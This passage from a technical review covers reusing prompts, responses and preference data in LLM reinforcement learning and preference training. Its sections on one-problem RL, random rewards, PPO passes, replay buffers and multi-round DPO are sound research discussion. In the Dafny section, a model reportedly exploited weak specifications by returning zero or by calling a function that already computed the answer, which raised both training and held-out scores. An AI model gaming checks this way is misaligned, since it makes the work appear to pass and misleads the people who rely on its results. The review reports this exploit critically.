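Each update tends to raise a prompt's pass rate, so the prompt contributes less as the policy learns it. At a pass rate of 0.99, 92% of groups of eight responses have equal rewards and therefore no effect. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) uses a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and shows that the expected squared size of a prompt's gradient is then proportional to the reward variance, which is highest at a pass rate of 0.5.

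In reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1, a prompt that the model already solves has little further effect on training, whereas the SFT and DPO losses keep updating the model on examples it already gets right.

The same formula gives a reason to revisit hard prompts. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 also produces mixed groups only 8% of the time, so the policy learns little from it in the first epoch. If training on other problems raises the pass rate to 0.2, 83% of its groups will be mixed, and the second visit will be far more useful than the first.

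Larger groups also make better use of each prompt. Tan and colleagues tried groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 with 7-billion-parameter models, and groups of 32 gave the best results for a given number of prompts. Smaller groups did better when compute was limited.

### Twenty-five repetitions without a clear loss

Tan and colleagues also compared repeated and new prompts by training Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. They kept the total number of prompt visits the same and varied the number of different problems. Each smaller set was a separate random sample with a similar mix of difficulty, and every pass went from easy problems to hard ones. They measured the share of 500 held-out problems that the model failed to solve.

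Using each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference, but at 100 repetitions the models clearly overfitted. If training went through 50,000 problems in total, counting repeats, 25 repetitions would mean 2,000 different problems, for example, and 100 would mean only 500. All 500 would fit into a single batch of the size used in the experiments, so every update would draw on the whole dataset.

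Small losses could have gone unnoticed because, in the main experiments, the 7-billion-parameter base model's failure rate had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across repeated runs. The held-out problems also came from the same source as the training problems. Training on the full dataset improved scores on other mathematics tests but barely changed results in code and science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. The reuse experiment doesn't show whether repetition worsens that decline.

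Repeated prompts were about as good as new ones here, whereas in long-CoT fine-tuning, repeated traces were much better than new ones. The difference may be because an unfinished response earns no reward in reinforcement learning, so the policy can learn to finish its solutions without seeing the same text many times.

### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) filled each batch with 128 copies of a single mathematics problem and sampled eight responses to each copy, for 1,024 responses per step. Their best-known problem is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Its reference answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong, since the correct value rounds to 12.7.

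The table compares this with training on 1,209 problems. Scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last column is the gain from one problem divided by the gain from all 1,209.

| Model | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 65% |
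| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% | 59% |

Training on one problem was nearly enough for the two Qwen models specialized in mathematics, but not for the others. Wang and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best benchmark average from each run, which hides later declines. The distilled DeepSeek model began to get worse after about 100 steps when trained on one problem, but kept improving for longer when trained on four or sixteen. Llama got worse before step 200 in almost every run, including the one with 1,209 problems.

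Accuracy on the sail problem approached 100% within 100 steps, yet the average test score rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. With a second problem, the test score rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The model may have kept learning from solved problems because it still failed on them occasionally. At a pass rate of 0.99, about ten of the 128 groups in each batch contain a failure. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading out its predictions, also helped. Without it, the model improved little after step 150.

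Overfitting appeared only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million responses to the same problem. The model's reasoning on the sail problem turned into unreadable text in several languages with the correct calculation mixed in, but its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not penalize the unreadable text.

### What one problem teaches

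Much of the gain came from responses reaching a final answer. About 40% of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses on MATH-500 originally ended in repeated text, which could prevent them from reaching one. Wang and colleagues tried rewarding any response with a readable final answer, correct or not. This raised accuracy from 36.0% to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when they rewarded correct answers, so four fifths of the improvement didn't depend on checking the answer. Reaching an answer accounted for a similarly large part of the gain from repeated long-CoT traces.

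The models also had much of the mathematical ability before reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a model-written solution in the prompt, without any further training, the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%. Reinforcement learning on the same problem gave a score of 79.2%.

The reference answer still mattered. Changing it to 4, a wrong answer that the model could learn to give, lowered the trained model's score to 57.0%. Changing it to a number that the model never guessed resulted in a score of 64.4%. When the dataset contains only one problem, a wrong label that the model can learn does more harm than one that never produces a reward.

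Later tests suggest that a stronger model gains less from training on a single problem. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained a model that already averaged 53.23 points on its benchmarks. Training on a random problem raised the average by 0.08 points, and training on a problem chosen to suit the model's current ability raised it by 0.93. Wang and colleagues found that most problems improved scores, but their models started with much lower scores and had more unfinished answers to fix.

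*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base without correct answers, using a reward based on the model's own confidence. Each of six separate runs used a single problem for 100 epochs. The responses with the highest rewards were mostly wrong, yet the model went from wrong to right on two problems outside the training set. Two test problems are very few, but the result fits the idea that training on one problem mainly strengthens behaviors the model already has.

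Claims that such training also helps in other subjects need particular care. Wang and colleagues report that training on one mathematics problem raised a Qwen model's score on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, from 30.2% to as much as 33.4%. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) studied other models trained with reinforcement learning and found that 82% of their apparent gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics came from answer format. Before that training, the models often gave the right answer in ordinary text, which some scoring programs missed. Lyu did not test the single-problem models, but a gain of three points could easily have the same cause.

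### Improvement under random rewards

Baroian and Berger got a similar result with 32 prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on the same 32 problems at every step did as well as or better than a model trained on a dataset of 13,000. But they considered their Qwen2.5-Math experiments invalid, because models of this family can improve even when the rewards are random.

In one study summarized in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. If almost any training raises a model's score, a good result with 32 repeated prompts is weak evidence that repetition is safe.

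Random rewards don't favor any response, so before clipping their pushes should cancel out on average. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the improvement:

- Clipping may treat probable and improbable tokens differently and so strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy.
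- The model may have seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%.
- Stronger models may be more likely to improve, whatever their family. One study found gains in some models other than Qwen and judged the effect of clipping too small to explain them.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama. The instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model gained little, so part of the original improvement may come from learning the expected format. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained different checkpoints of OLMo 2 on identical responses with identical random rewards, and the results still differed, so they must depend partly on the model being trained and not only on which responses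 were rewarded.

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) gives further evidence that the starting model shapes the result. Duan tested ten models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, including three trained on one or a few examples and one trained with spurious rewards. Independent runs largely improved on the same rarely solved problems. But across problems, the average gains from starting with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from starting with a distilled Qwen model had a correlation of only 0.25. The training data and method could still matter, because the consistency is in the average over runs, and most of the variation within a single run was specific to that run.

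This also weakens the result of Tan and colleagues somewhat, because their reuse experiment used Qwen2.5 models. They confirmed their broader findings on Llama 3, but not the limit of 25 repetitions. They did find harm at 100 repetitions, so their test could detect at least severe overfitting.

### Choosing which prompts to repeat

Prompt Replay, a method by Baroian and Berger, reuses the prompts from which the policy can learn most. After each step, it stores prompts with a pass rate between 0.25 and 0.75. A stored prompt can return after ten steps, and prompts with pass rates closest to 0.5 return first. The policy generates new responses each time. Replayed prompts can fill up to 75% of a batch, and each can return at most 15 times before it goes back to the ordinary pool. Baroian and Berger ran their main experiments on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B, after small tests to check that random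 rewards did not improve these models.

The method worked as intended at first. Fewer groups contained only wrong answers, the average advantage was larger, and accuracy rose faster than with ordinary sampling, but then progress stopped. In the two experiments where Baroian and Berger ran the baseline for longer, the baseline's accuracy leveled off about two points higher than the method's.

The researchers suggest that they repeated a small number of prompts too often. A two-point difference is also about the margin of error they assume for such runs, and they ran each experiment only once. The evidence for the early gain is stronger than the evidence for the later loss. Choosing medium-difficulty prompts saves compute by avoiding groups that provide no training signal, but it may not raise the final score.

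### Runs that got worse

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained a Qwen model to work with software tools. The model has 122 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are active at a time. It was trained on 363 office tasks, such as filling in spreadsheets and scheduling, and a successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns. After SFT and one epoch of reinforcement learning, the model solved 27.5% of 40 held-out tasks, up from 10.0%, and 31.8% of the tasks in Toolathlon, an outside benchmark, up from 22.2%.

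A second epoch of reinforcement learning brought no improvement. Entropy fell from about 0.9 to 0.6, and the reward on the training tasks declined. By the third epoch, performance had dropped further. Mehta and colleagues see this as overfitting and suggest adding more varied tasks instead of more epochs.

The fall in reward on the training tasks looks more like unstable training than ordinary overfitting, which would have kept that reward rising. The learning rate stayed constant and the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak. There was only one run, so we can't separate the effects of instability from those of repetition.

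A run on computer-checked programs looked more like ordinary overfitting. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 tasks in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier can prove that a program meets its specification. A verified program earned a reward of 1, a program that compiled but did not pass verification earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. A later run used 919 tasks, chosen to exclude those with weak or revealing specifications.

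| Run | Epochs | Training reward | Held-out reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 618 tasks, start | 0 | not reported | 0.022 |
| 618 tasks, best checkpoint | 11.3 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| 618 tasks, end | 13.2 | 0.752 | 0.539 |
| 919 filtered tasks, start | 0 | not reported | 0.003 |
| 919 filtered tasks, best checkpoint | 5.7 | 0.197 | 0.247 |
| 919 filtered tasks, end | 7.1 | 0.090 | 0.097 |

In the first run, the training reward kept rising after the held-out reward had peaked, but the held-out reward fell by only 0.042. It was measured with single attempts at 265 tasks, and the peak is the best of many measurements, so some decline was likely by chance alone. The run shows more clearly that a model can keep improving through about 11 epochs.

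It is less clear what the model improved at. Some specifications required only that the result not be negative, and the model learned to return zero. Others included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. The held-out tasks had similar weaknesses, so the same exploits also raised the held-out score. Testing on held-out tasks can detect memorization of the training tasks without detecting exploits that work on both sets.

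On the filtered tasks, both rewards fell by more than half between epochs 5.7 and 7.1. As with the office tasks, the drop was on the training set, so simple overfitting doesn't explain it.

### Epoch counts and what may decide the outcome

A prompt visit in the table is one appearance of a prompt in training, however many responses the policy samples.

| Study | Unique prompts | Epochs | Prompt visits |
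|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues, final model | 363 | 1 | 363 |
| Max Tan, first run | 618 | 13 | 8,000 |
| *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* | 3,506 | 4 | 14,000 |
| *Where and What to Reward?* | about 5,000 | 15 | 61,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, one problem | 1 | 256,000 | 256,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 100,000 | 8 | 800,000 |

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used four epochs to train a model that looks for counterexamples. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) used 15 epochs, both for mathematics problems with checkable answers and for chat prompts scored by a reward model. Neither number comes from a comparison of different epoch counts.

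The number of repetitions alone can't explain the results. The office-task model had stopped improving by the end of its second epoch, after 726 prompt visits, while a model trained on one mathematics problem improved for well over a thousand steps.

The number and variety of tasks probably matter. Wang and colleagues' distilled model remained stable for longer with four problems than with one, and Tan and colleagues saw harm only when they cut the number of problems to a hundredth. Mathematics problems may also share more methods than office tasks do. For example, a model that learns to finish its reasoning on one mathematics problem can use that habit on most others, but learning a good way to fill in one spreadsheet may not help it with a calendar.

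Whether a prompt eventually stops providing a training signal depends on the kind of reward. A reward model almost never gives two responses the same score, so even a well-learned prompt keeps producing nonzero advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these advantages large even when the scores barely differ. If half of a group scores 5.01 and the other half 4.99, the advantages are 1 and −1, just as they would be for scores of 10 and 0. More epochs can therefore keep pushing the policy toward small quirks of the reward model. Partial credit can have a similar effect. In the Dafny run, a group with no verified programs could still push the policy toward programs that compiled but failed verification, and Max Tan observed such a drift.

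Low entropy can also make further epochs less useful, because mixed groups become rarer and a hard prompt may never produce the one success it needs. The entropy bonus in the single-problem experiments helped delay this. The fall in entropy in the office-task run fits this explanation, but it could be a symptom of the decline rather than its cause.

That model had also seen its prompts before the first epoch of reinforcement learning. Mehta and colleagues had already fine-tuned it on 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model at the same 363 tasks, an average of about eight per task. The attempts differed from one another, which should have limited memorization of exact text, but the model may have settled on particular ways to do each task before reinforcement learning began. Using half of the tasks for SFT and the other half for reinforcement learning would show how much the overlap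 mattered.

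## Reusing sampled responses in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also train on the same responses more than once. This reduces the need for sampling, which is slow because a language model writes its responses one token at a time. Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *ReFlow* that sampling can take around 80% of total training time. Even so, Baroian and Berger note that GRPO typically discards each response after a single update.

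### How PPO passes over a batch

The practice of training on a batch several times comes from PPO, the method behind InstructGPT. PPO repeats the following steps:

1. The current policy samples a batch of responses, and the system stores the probability of each sampled token.
2. A reward model or an answer checker scores the responses.
3. A second model, the critic, predicts the reward, and the advantage measures how far the actual reward exceeds that prediction.
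4. The trainer splits the batch into minibatches and makes one update on each. Going through all of them once is a pass, or inner epoch.
5. The trainer may make further passes over the same responses.
6. It discards the batch, and the updated policy samples a new one.

Ouyang and colleagues used batches of 512 responses and minibatches of 64, so each pass made eight updates. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a guide to training models that summarize posts, made four passes over each batch of 512, with one update per pass. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trained models to use tools, made four passes over each batch of 1,280 responses in minibatches of 64, or 80 updates per batch. Its run trained on every response four times but covered only three quarters of the available prompts.

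By the last of those 80 updates, the responses come from a policy that is 79 updates old. Extra passes therefore train the model on the same text again, and that text comes from an increasingly outdated policy. Splitting a batch into minibatches makes the responses outdated even in a single pass, because the policy changes after each minibatch.

### What clipping does on a second pass

PPO uses the same clipped objective as GRPO, usually with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at sampling. The table shows an invented example in which the policy samples a token with probability 0.20 and then trains on it for three passes, either in a good response (advantage 1) or in a bad one (advantage −1). The push is the size of the objective's gradient with respect to the token's log-probability.

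| Pass | Good response: probability | Ratio | Push | Bad response: probability | Ratio | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | up, 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | down, 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 1.15 | up, 1.15 | 0.17 | 0.85 | down, 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.25 | none | 0.15 | 0.75 | none |

By the third pass, the token no longer contributes to the update. Its probability can still move, because training on other tokens changes the same parameters. Clipping also works in only one direction. If a token from a bad response has become three times as probable since sampling, the update still pushes its probability down, three times as strongly as it did originally.

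When the trainer makes a single update on the whole batch, every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping never acts.

### Why old responses mislead

The ratios are meant to correct for the responses having been sampled from an earlier version of the policy. If the policy has become half as likely to write a response, that response should count half as much. The exact weight for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, which can become extreme when the response is long. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% less probable, the product is 0.00004, and if each has become 1% more probable, it is about 21,000. A few responses would then dominate the estimate and make it very noisy. For a 50-token summary, the same changes give weights of 0.61 and 1.64, which may be one reason recipes for short answers could make four passes.

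PPO and GRPO avoid most of this noise by weighting each token by its own ratio alone. This introduces bias because it ignores how likely the current policy is to write the text before the token. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, traced a collapse in training to this omission. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on batches large enough for 1,024 updates each. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, clipping removed more and more tokens from the gradient, and accuracy leveled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed.

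Before the collapse, many tokens from low-scoring responses had become far less probable than when the policy sampled them. Removing only the tokens with extremely small probability ratios did not prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens that came after them did. Those later tokens had ordinary ratios, so clipping did not exclude them, but they followed text that the policy had become very unlikely to write.

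### One update per batch or several

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, reviewed 74 of their own training runs on mathematics. They counted a run as failed if its entropy fell below 35% or rose above 180% of its starting value. With several updates per batch, 23 of 29 runs failed. With one update per batch, 8 of 45 failed, none of them among the 25 runs that used batches of 1,024 responses.

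The runs also differed in reward, starting model, response length and clipping range, so they were not a controlled experiment. All eight single-update runs that failed used smaller batches and rewards that the team later dropped. Clipping evidently gave little protection, though, because all eight multi-update runs with the standard 20% limit failed. Li and colleagues counted updates from both extra passes and smaller minibatches, so the age of the responses could have caused the failures even if no response was repeated.

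*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that making several passes over the same responses destabilized PPO, and settled on one. *Turn-PPO* (2025), which trains agents on tasks with many turns, recommends trying smaller minibatches before adding passes, because heavy reuse risks overfitting.

An experiment by Tian, Xie and Wei supports smaller minibatches. They sampled one fixed set of responses and trained on it once. With 32 prompts per update, the model made 1,259 updates and averaged 44.2% on five mathematics benchmarks. With 256 prompts per update, it made 157 updates and averaged 41.9%. The benefit of the additional updates outweighed the harm from making the responses more out of date.

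### Old responses used only once

Asynchronous training shows the effect of a response's age more directly. Sampling and training run at the same time on separate GPUs, so the trainer receives responses from earlier versions of the policy, but it normally uses each one once. This reduces waiting time but not the number of responses that must be sampled.

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 competition problems. They varied the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes, when the sampling GPUs receive the latest parameters. The table shows when the reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

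| Updates between refreshes | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | Rate $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | Rate $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | update 32 | update 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | update 32 | update 64 | update 160 | stable |
| 32 | update 32 | update 64 | update 160 | update 320 |

Runs were stable when the interval multiplied by the learning rate was at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ and collapsed when it was $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more. Doubling the interval therefore required roughly halving the learning rate, which slows learning and offsets some of the time saved. Among the runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate, so a lower rate can delay collapse until after a short test ends. Song and colleagues could locate each collapse only to the nearest refresh, and they ran most settings with one seed.

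The product can't be a universal limit. At 1,024 updates between refreshes, it would require a learning rate of about $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$, too low for a model to learn much in a few thousand updates. Tian, Xie and Wei trained at that interval with ordinary clipping and got worse but still useful results. They then combined the looser clipping range with a rule that drops a low-scoring response once any of its tokens has become extremely improbable. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks and total training time for 4,096 updates. All runs sampled the same number of responses.

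| Model | Refresh every 4 updates | Every 1,024, ordinary clipping | Every 1,024, modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6%, 22.7 h | 18.3%, 19.3 h | 22.9%, 18.6 h |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3%, 23.7 h | 41.8%, 17.9 h | 48.0%, 18.1 h |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5%, 20.5 h | 25.5%, 13.3 h | 29.7%, 12.4 h |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3%, 58.2 h | 41.2%, 23.6 h | 48.2%, 25.9 h |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.1%, 61.9 h | 60.2%, 54.5 h | 68.6%, 51.3 h |

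Without the modification, training on old responses lowered scores by 4 to 9 points. With it, four of the five models did at least as well as with frequent refreshes and finished 17% to 40% sooner. The fifth, Qwen3-8B, finished 55% sooner but scored 2.1 points lower. These runs were faster because they switched less often between sampling and training. The scores are from each run's best checkpoint, so they would not show a later decline.

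Tolerating old responses does not guarantee a faster run. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) report no loss of performance with their method, M2PO, when responses are at least 256 updates old. In the comparison by Tian, Xie and Wei, M2PO at 1,024 updates stayed within two points of ordinary GRPO but took longer on two of the five models.

Older responses can also be less accurate simply because they answer harder problems. In *DORA* (2026), an asynchronous training system, 58.9% of fresh responses were correct, compared with 55.6% of those from the previous version of the model, but the gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. Harder problems lead to longer responses, which are more likely to be unfinished when the parameters change. Even with equal accuracy, the older responses may still be less useful for training.

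### Replay buffers

A replay buffer stores responses and mixes them into later batches. This spreads the repetition out, instead of making several passes in a row.

Tian, Su and colleagues first tried reusing a fixed share of the previous step's responses, which slowed learning and lowered the final reward of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their system instead limits replayed responses to half of a batch, requires them to be at most one version old, and gives them half the normal weight. When half the batch is replayed, those responses have a third of the influence on the update.

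They justify the lower weight with a formula for the error in the gradient. If $a$ is the share of influence that replayed responses have, then

$$\text{error} \le (1-a)^2 v_{\text{fresh}} + a^2 \left(v_{\text{replay}} + \text{bias}^2\right)$$

where each $v$ is the variance of a gradient estimate. Suppose half of a batch is fresh, both variances are 1 and the squared bias is 2. Using only the fresh half gives an error of 1. Adding the replayed half at full weight also gives 1, so it achieves nothing. The best share is a quarter, which gives 0.75. Replacing the replayed half with fresh responses would give 0.5, so replay is better than a smaller batch but worse than new data. The formula assumes that errors in the two halves are unrelated, which is doubtful when the model has just trained on the replayed responses.

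In tests on up to 128 GPUs, the system processed 1.07 to 2.06 times as many tokens per second as competing systems, with similar training rewards. These figures overstate the benefit of reusing responses, because replayed tokens count toward the total and some of the speed comes from better scheduling. More convincingly, an 8-billion-parameter model reached similar training rewards in substantially less time. Tian, Su and colleagues did not compare scores on held-out tests.

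Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*, studied how much to reuse sampled responses. A technical summary of their work, *RL Experience Replay* (2026), reports that reuse saved up to 40% of sampling compute without reducing accuracy. In one setup, they used five GPUs for sampling and three for training instead of six and two. If the original split produced responses just as fast as training used them, the new split used each response in 1.8 updates on average, and each update took a third less compute.

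Replay also improved pass@k more than single-attempt accuracy. Repeating SFT data usually makes a model's answers less varied, but replaying responses may slow the loss of variety during RL because they come from earlier, often less confident versions of the policy.

Some buffers are meant to improve learning more than to save compute. *RLEP* (2025) collects correct responses in a preliminary run and adds a few to each group of fresh ones. If all eight fresh responses are wrong, the group provides no learning signal in ordinary GRPO. Adding two stored successes provides a signal, with advantages of 2 for the successes and −0.5 for the failures. The preliminary run increases the total amount of sampling.

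*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) keeps every fresh response, adds stored ones with large advantages, and deletes stored responses that exceed an age limit. This method did better than ordinary GRPO and simple replay on mathematics with three sizes of Qwen3.

### When a second use pays

The time that reuse can save depends on how long sampling takes compared with training. If sampling a batch takes $s$ times as long as an update on it, and each response is used for $k$ updates, the average time per update, including sampling, is $1 + s/k$ times that of the update alone. If sampling takes 80% of the total time, it takes four times as long as training.

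| Uses of each response | Saving per update if sampling costs 4 times as much as training | Saving if they cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 25% |
| 4 | 60% | 38% |
| 8 | 70% | 44% |

In the first case, using responses twice is worthwhile if an average update still makes at least 60% as much progress as it would with fresh responses. In the second case, the threshold is 75%. Each additional use saves less than the one before, while the responses become more outdated. Going from four uses to eight in the first case saves only another 10 percentage points.

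Allowing older responses involves the same trade-off. In *RLAX* (2025), a training system for Google's TPU chips, raising the age limit from 16 to 32 cut the average step from 75 to 45 seconds, also a 40% reduction. The reward rose faster per hour, but *RLAX* warns that very old responses can slow learning per step and that the best limit depends on the task.

Reuse is therefore most promising for long reasoning and for agents that wait on tools, where sampling takes up most of the time and compute. The evidence favors replaying a limited share of recent responses over making several full passes. A developer who only needs more updates can first try smaller minibatches. When responses are short and quick to sample, a second pass saves little, and one unstable run can waste more time and compute than reuse would have saved.

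## Keeping or discarding preference data from earlier rounds

Replay buffers store responses briefly and then delete them. Preference pairs cost more than responses because each pair needs a label, so developers have a stronger reason to keep using the pairs after the policy has changed.

Many developers collect preference data in rounds. In each round they sample responses from the latest model, get labels from people or a reward model, and retrain. According to Interconnects' *frontier model post training*, Llama 2 went through five rounds of preference training, Llama 3.1 six, and Nvidia's Nemotron four. Developers work this way partly because annotation companies deliver data in batches and small early runs show whether a project is on track. New labels also keep the data close to the current model's responses. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes collecting more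 preferences during training as standard practice for this reason.

From the second round on, the developer must choose whether to train on only the newest preference pairs or on all pairs collected so far. The developer must also choose whether to continue from the last checkpoint or restart from the SFT model. Together, these choices determine how many times the final model has been trained on each pair.

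### How keeping data becomes repetition

Suppose a project has five rounds, collects 10,000 new pairs in each, and makes one pass over the chosen data per round.

| Start of each round | Training data | Passes over first-round pairs | Passes over fifth-round pairs | Pair visits by the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | all pairs so far | 5 | 1 | 150,000 |
| Last checkpoint | newest pairs | 1 | 1 | 50,000 |
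| SFT model | all pairs so far | 1 | 1 | 50,000 |
| SFT model | newest pairs | 0 | 1 | 10,000 |

In the first row, the developer would report one epoch per round, but the final model has trained on the first-round pairs five times. In general, with $R$ rounds of $E$ epochs each, the number of passes over a pair from round $k$ is

$$\text{passes} = E \times (R - k + 1)$$

With two epochs in each of five rounds, the first-round pairs get ten passes. They account for a third of all passes over the data, while the newest pairs account for only a fifteenth.

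Restarting on the full pool avoids this, but it doesn't save compute. The five runs contain 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 visits, which also add up to 150,000, but 100,000 of them were used to train models that the developer has since replaced.

A compromise is to continue from the last checkpoint and mix a small sample of old pairs into each round. If rounds two to five each add 2,500 pairs drawn at random from all earlier rounds, the average number of passes over a first-round pair is

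$$1 + 2{,}500 \times \left(\frac{1}{10{,}000} + \frac{1}{20{,}000} + \frac{1}{30{,}000} + \frac{1}{40{,}000}\right) \approx 1.5$$

The final model makes 60,000 visits in total, and the old data never disappears completely.

Continuing to train a reward model on the full pool repeats the pairs from earlier rounds, which breaks the one-epoch rule even if each round makes only one pass. In DPO, the effect of repeating a pair also depends on the reference model. Suppose the first round raises a pair's implicit reward margin to 3, with $\beta$ at 0.1. If the reference model stays fixed, the pair starts the next round with that margin, so another pass changes little. If the developer replaces the reference model with the latest checkpoint, every margin returns to zero and DPO weights the pair as heavily as it did at the start of the first round.

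Five rounds that each raise the margin from 0 to 3 would widen the log-probability gap between the two responses by 150 nats compared with the SFT model. With a fixed reference model, the same gap would correspond to a margin of 15. Training would practically never reach that margin, because the gradient weight there is about 0.0000003. Keeping old pairs while updating the reference model therefore removes the slowdown that normally limits repeated DPO training.

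### Meta's policies for Llama 2 and Llama 3

For Llama 2, Meta collected human comparisons every week and trained reward models on the growing dataset, which eventually held about 1.4 million of Meta's own comparisons. According to *Llama 2* (2023), reward models can quickly lose accuracy when the policy starts writing responses unlike those in their training data. Meta therefore gathered new comparisons with the latest models before each round of tuning.

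Meta also kept the old data when training the Llama 2 reward models, including about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, most of them between responses that Llama 2 had not written. Meta had used the public data to get started and saw no harm from leaving it in. The Llama 2 paper suggests that this data could help the reward models generalize and make them harder for the policy to exploit. Training lasted one epoch because longer training had led to overfitting in earlier experiments. The reward models started from chat model checkpoints rather than earlier reward models, so one epoch over the pool should mean one pass over each pair.

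Reward model accuracy kept rising as weekly data accumulated and had not leveled off by the end. This doesn't show how much the older comparisons contributed, because each larger dataset also contained newer ones.

Meta had worse results when it discarded old data for the policy. Until the fourth version of the chat model, it used only rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and trains on the one the reward model picks as best. Up to the third version, Meta used only answers from the previous version. The third version was better overall but had lost some skills, such as writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions, which it says fixed the problem and considerably improved performance.

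This is the most direct evidence for keeping old data, but it is limited. Meta noticed the lost skills by reading outputs and gives no figures for the improvement. Adding earlier answers may also have made the dataset larger and more varied. The earlier answers were single answers to imitate, not preference pairs, so the result may not carry over to DPO. The result fits Sheikh's replay experiment, in which a small share of earlier training data prevented most of the damage from later fine-tuning.

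In each of six rounds, Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on all the preference data available but ran DPO mainly on the latest batches. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that recent pairs come from the best models of the previous rounds, so they match the policy's own responses more closely.

The split makes sense because reward modeling and DPO use preference pairs differently. A reward model learns which of two texts is better, so an old pair can still teach it that an accurate answer beats an inaccurate one. DPO changes the probabilities of the two texts themselves. If the policy no longer writes anything like the rejected response, making that response even less probable does little to improve the policy's output.

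Meta started SFT from the pretrained model and then applied DPO, so a first-round preference pair left out of the sixth round had no direct effect on the final policy, though it could still affect it indirectly through the reward model. In each round, the latest chat model generated 10 to 30 responses to each prompt collected during annotation, and the reward model selected the best one for the SFT data. Prompts from earlier rounds could therefore be reused with new responses, much like Sheikh's training with fresh solutions. The final SFT mixture also deliberately repeated some high-quality sources several times and used only part of others.

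Meta did not publish a comparison of DPO on only the latest batches with DPO on all batches. It also added an SFT loss on the chosen responses, with a weight of 0.2, which could reduce the harm from repeating old pairs.

### When old labels follow old rules

Annotation guidelines also change between rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a chat model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The twelfth version used far too many emojis, so the team changed the guidelines and the data mixture for the next three.

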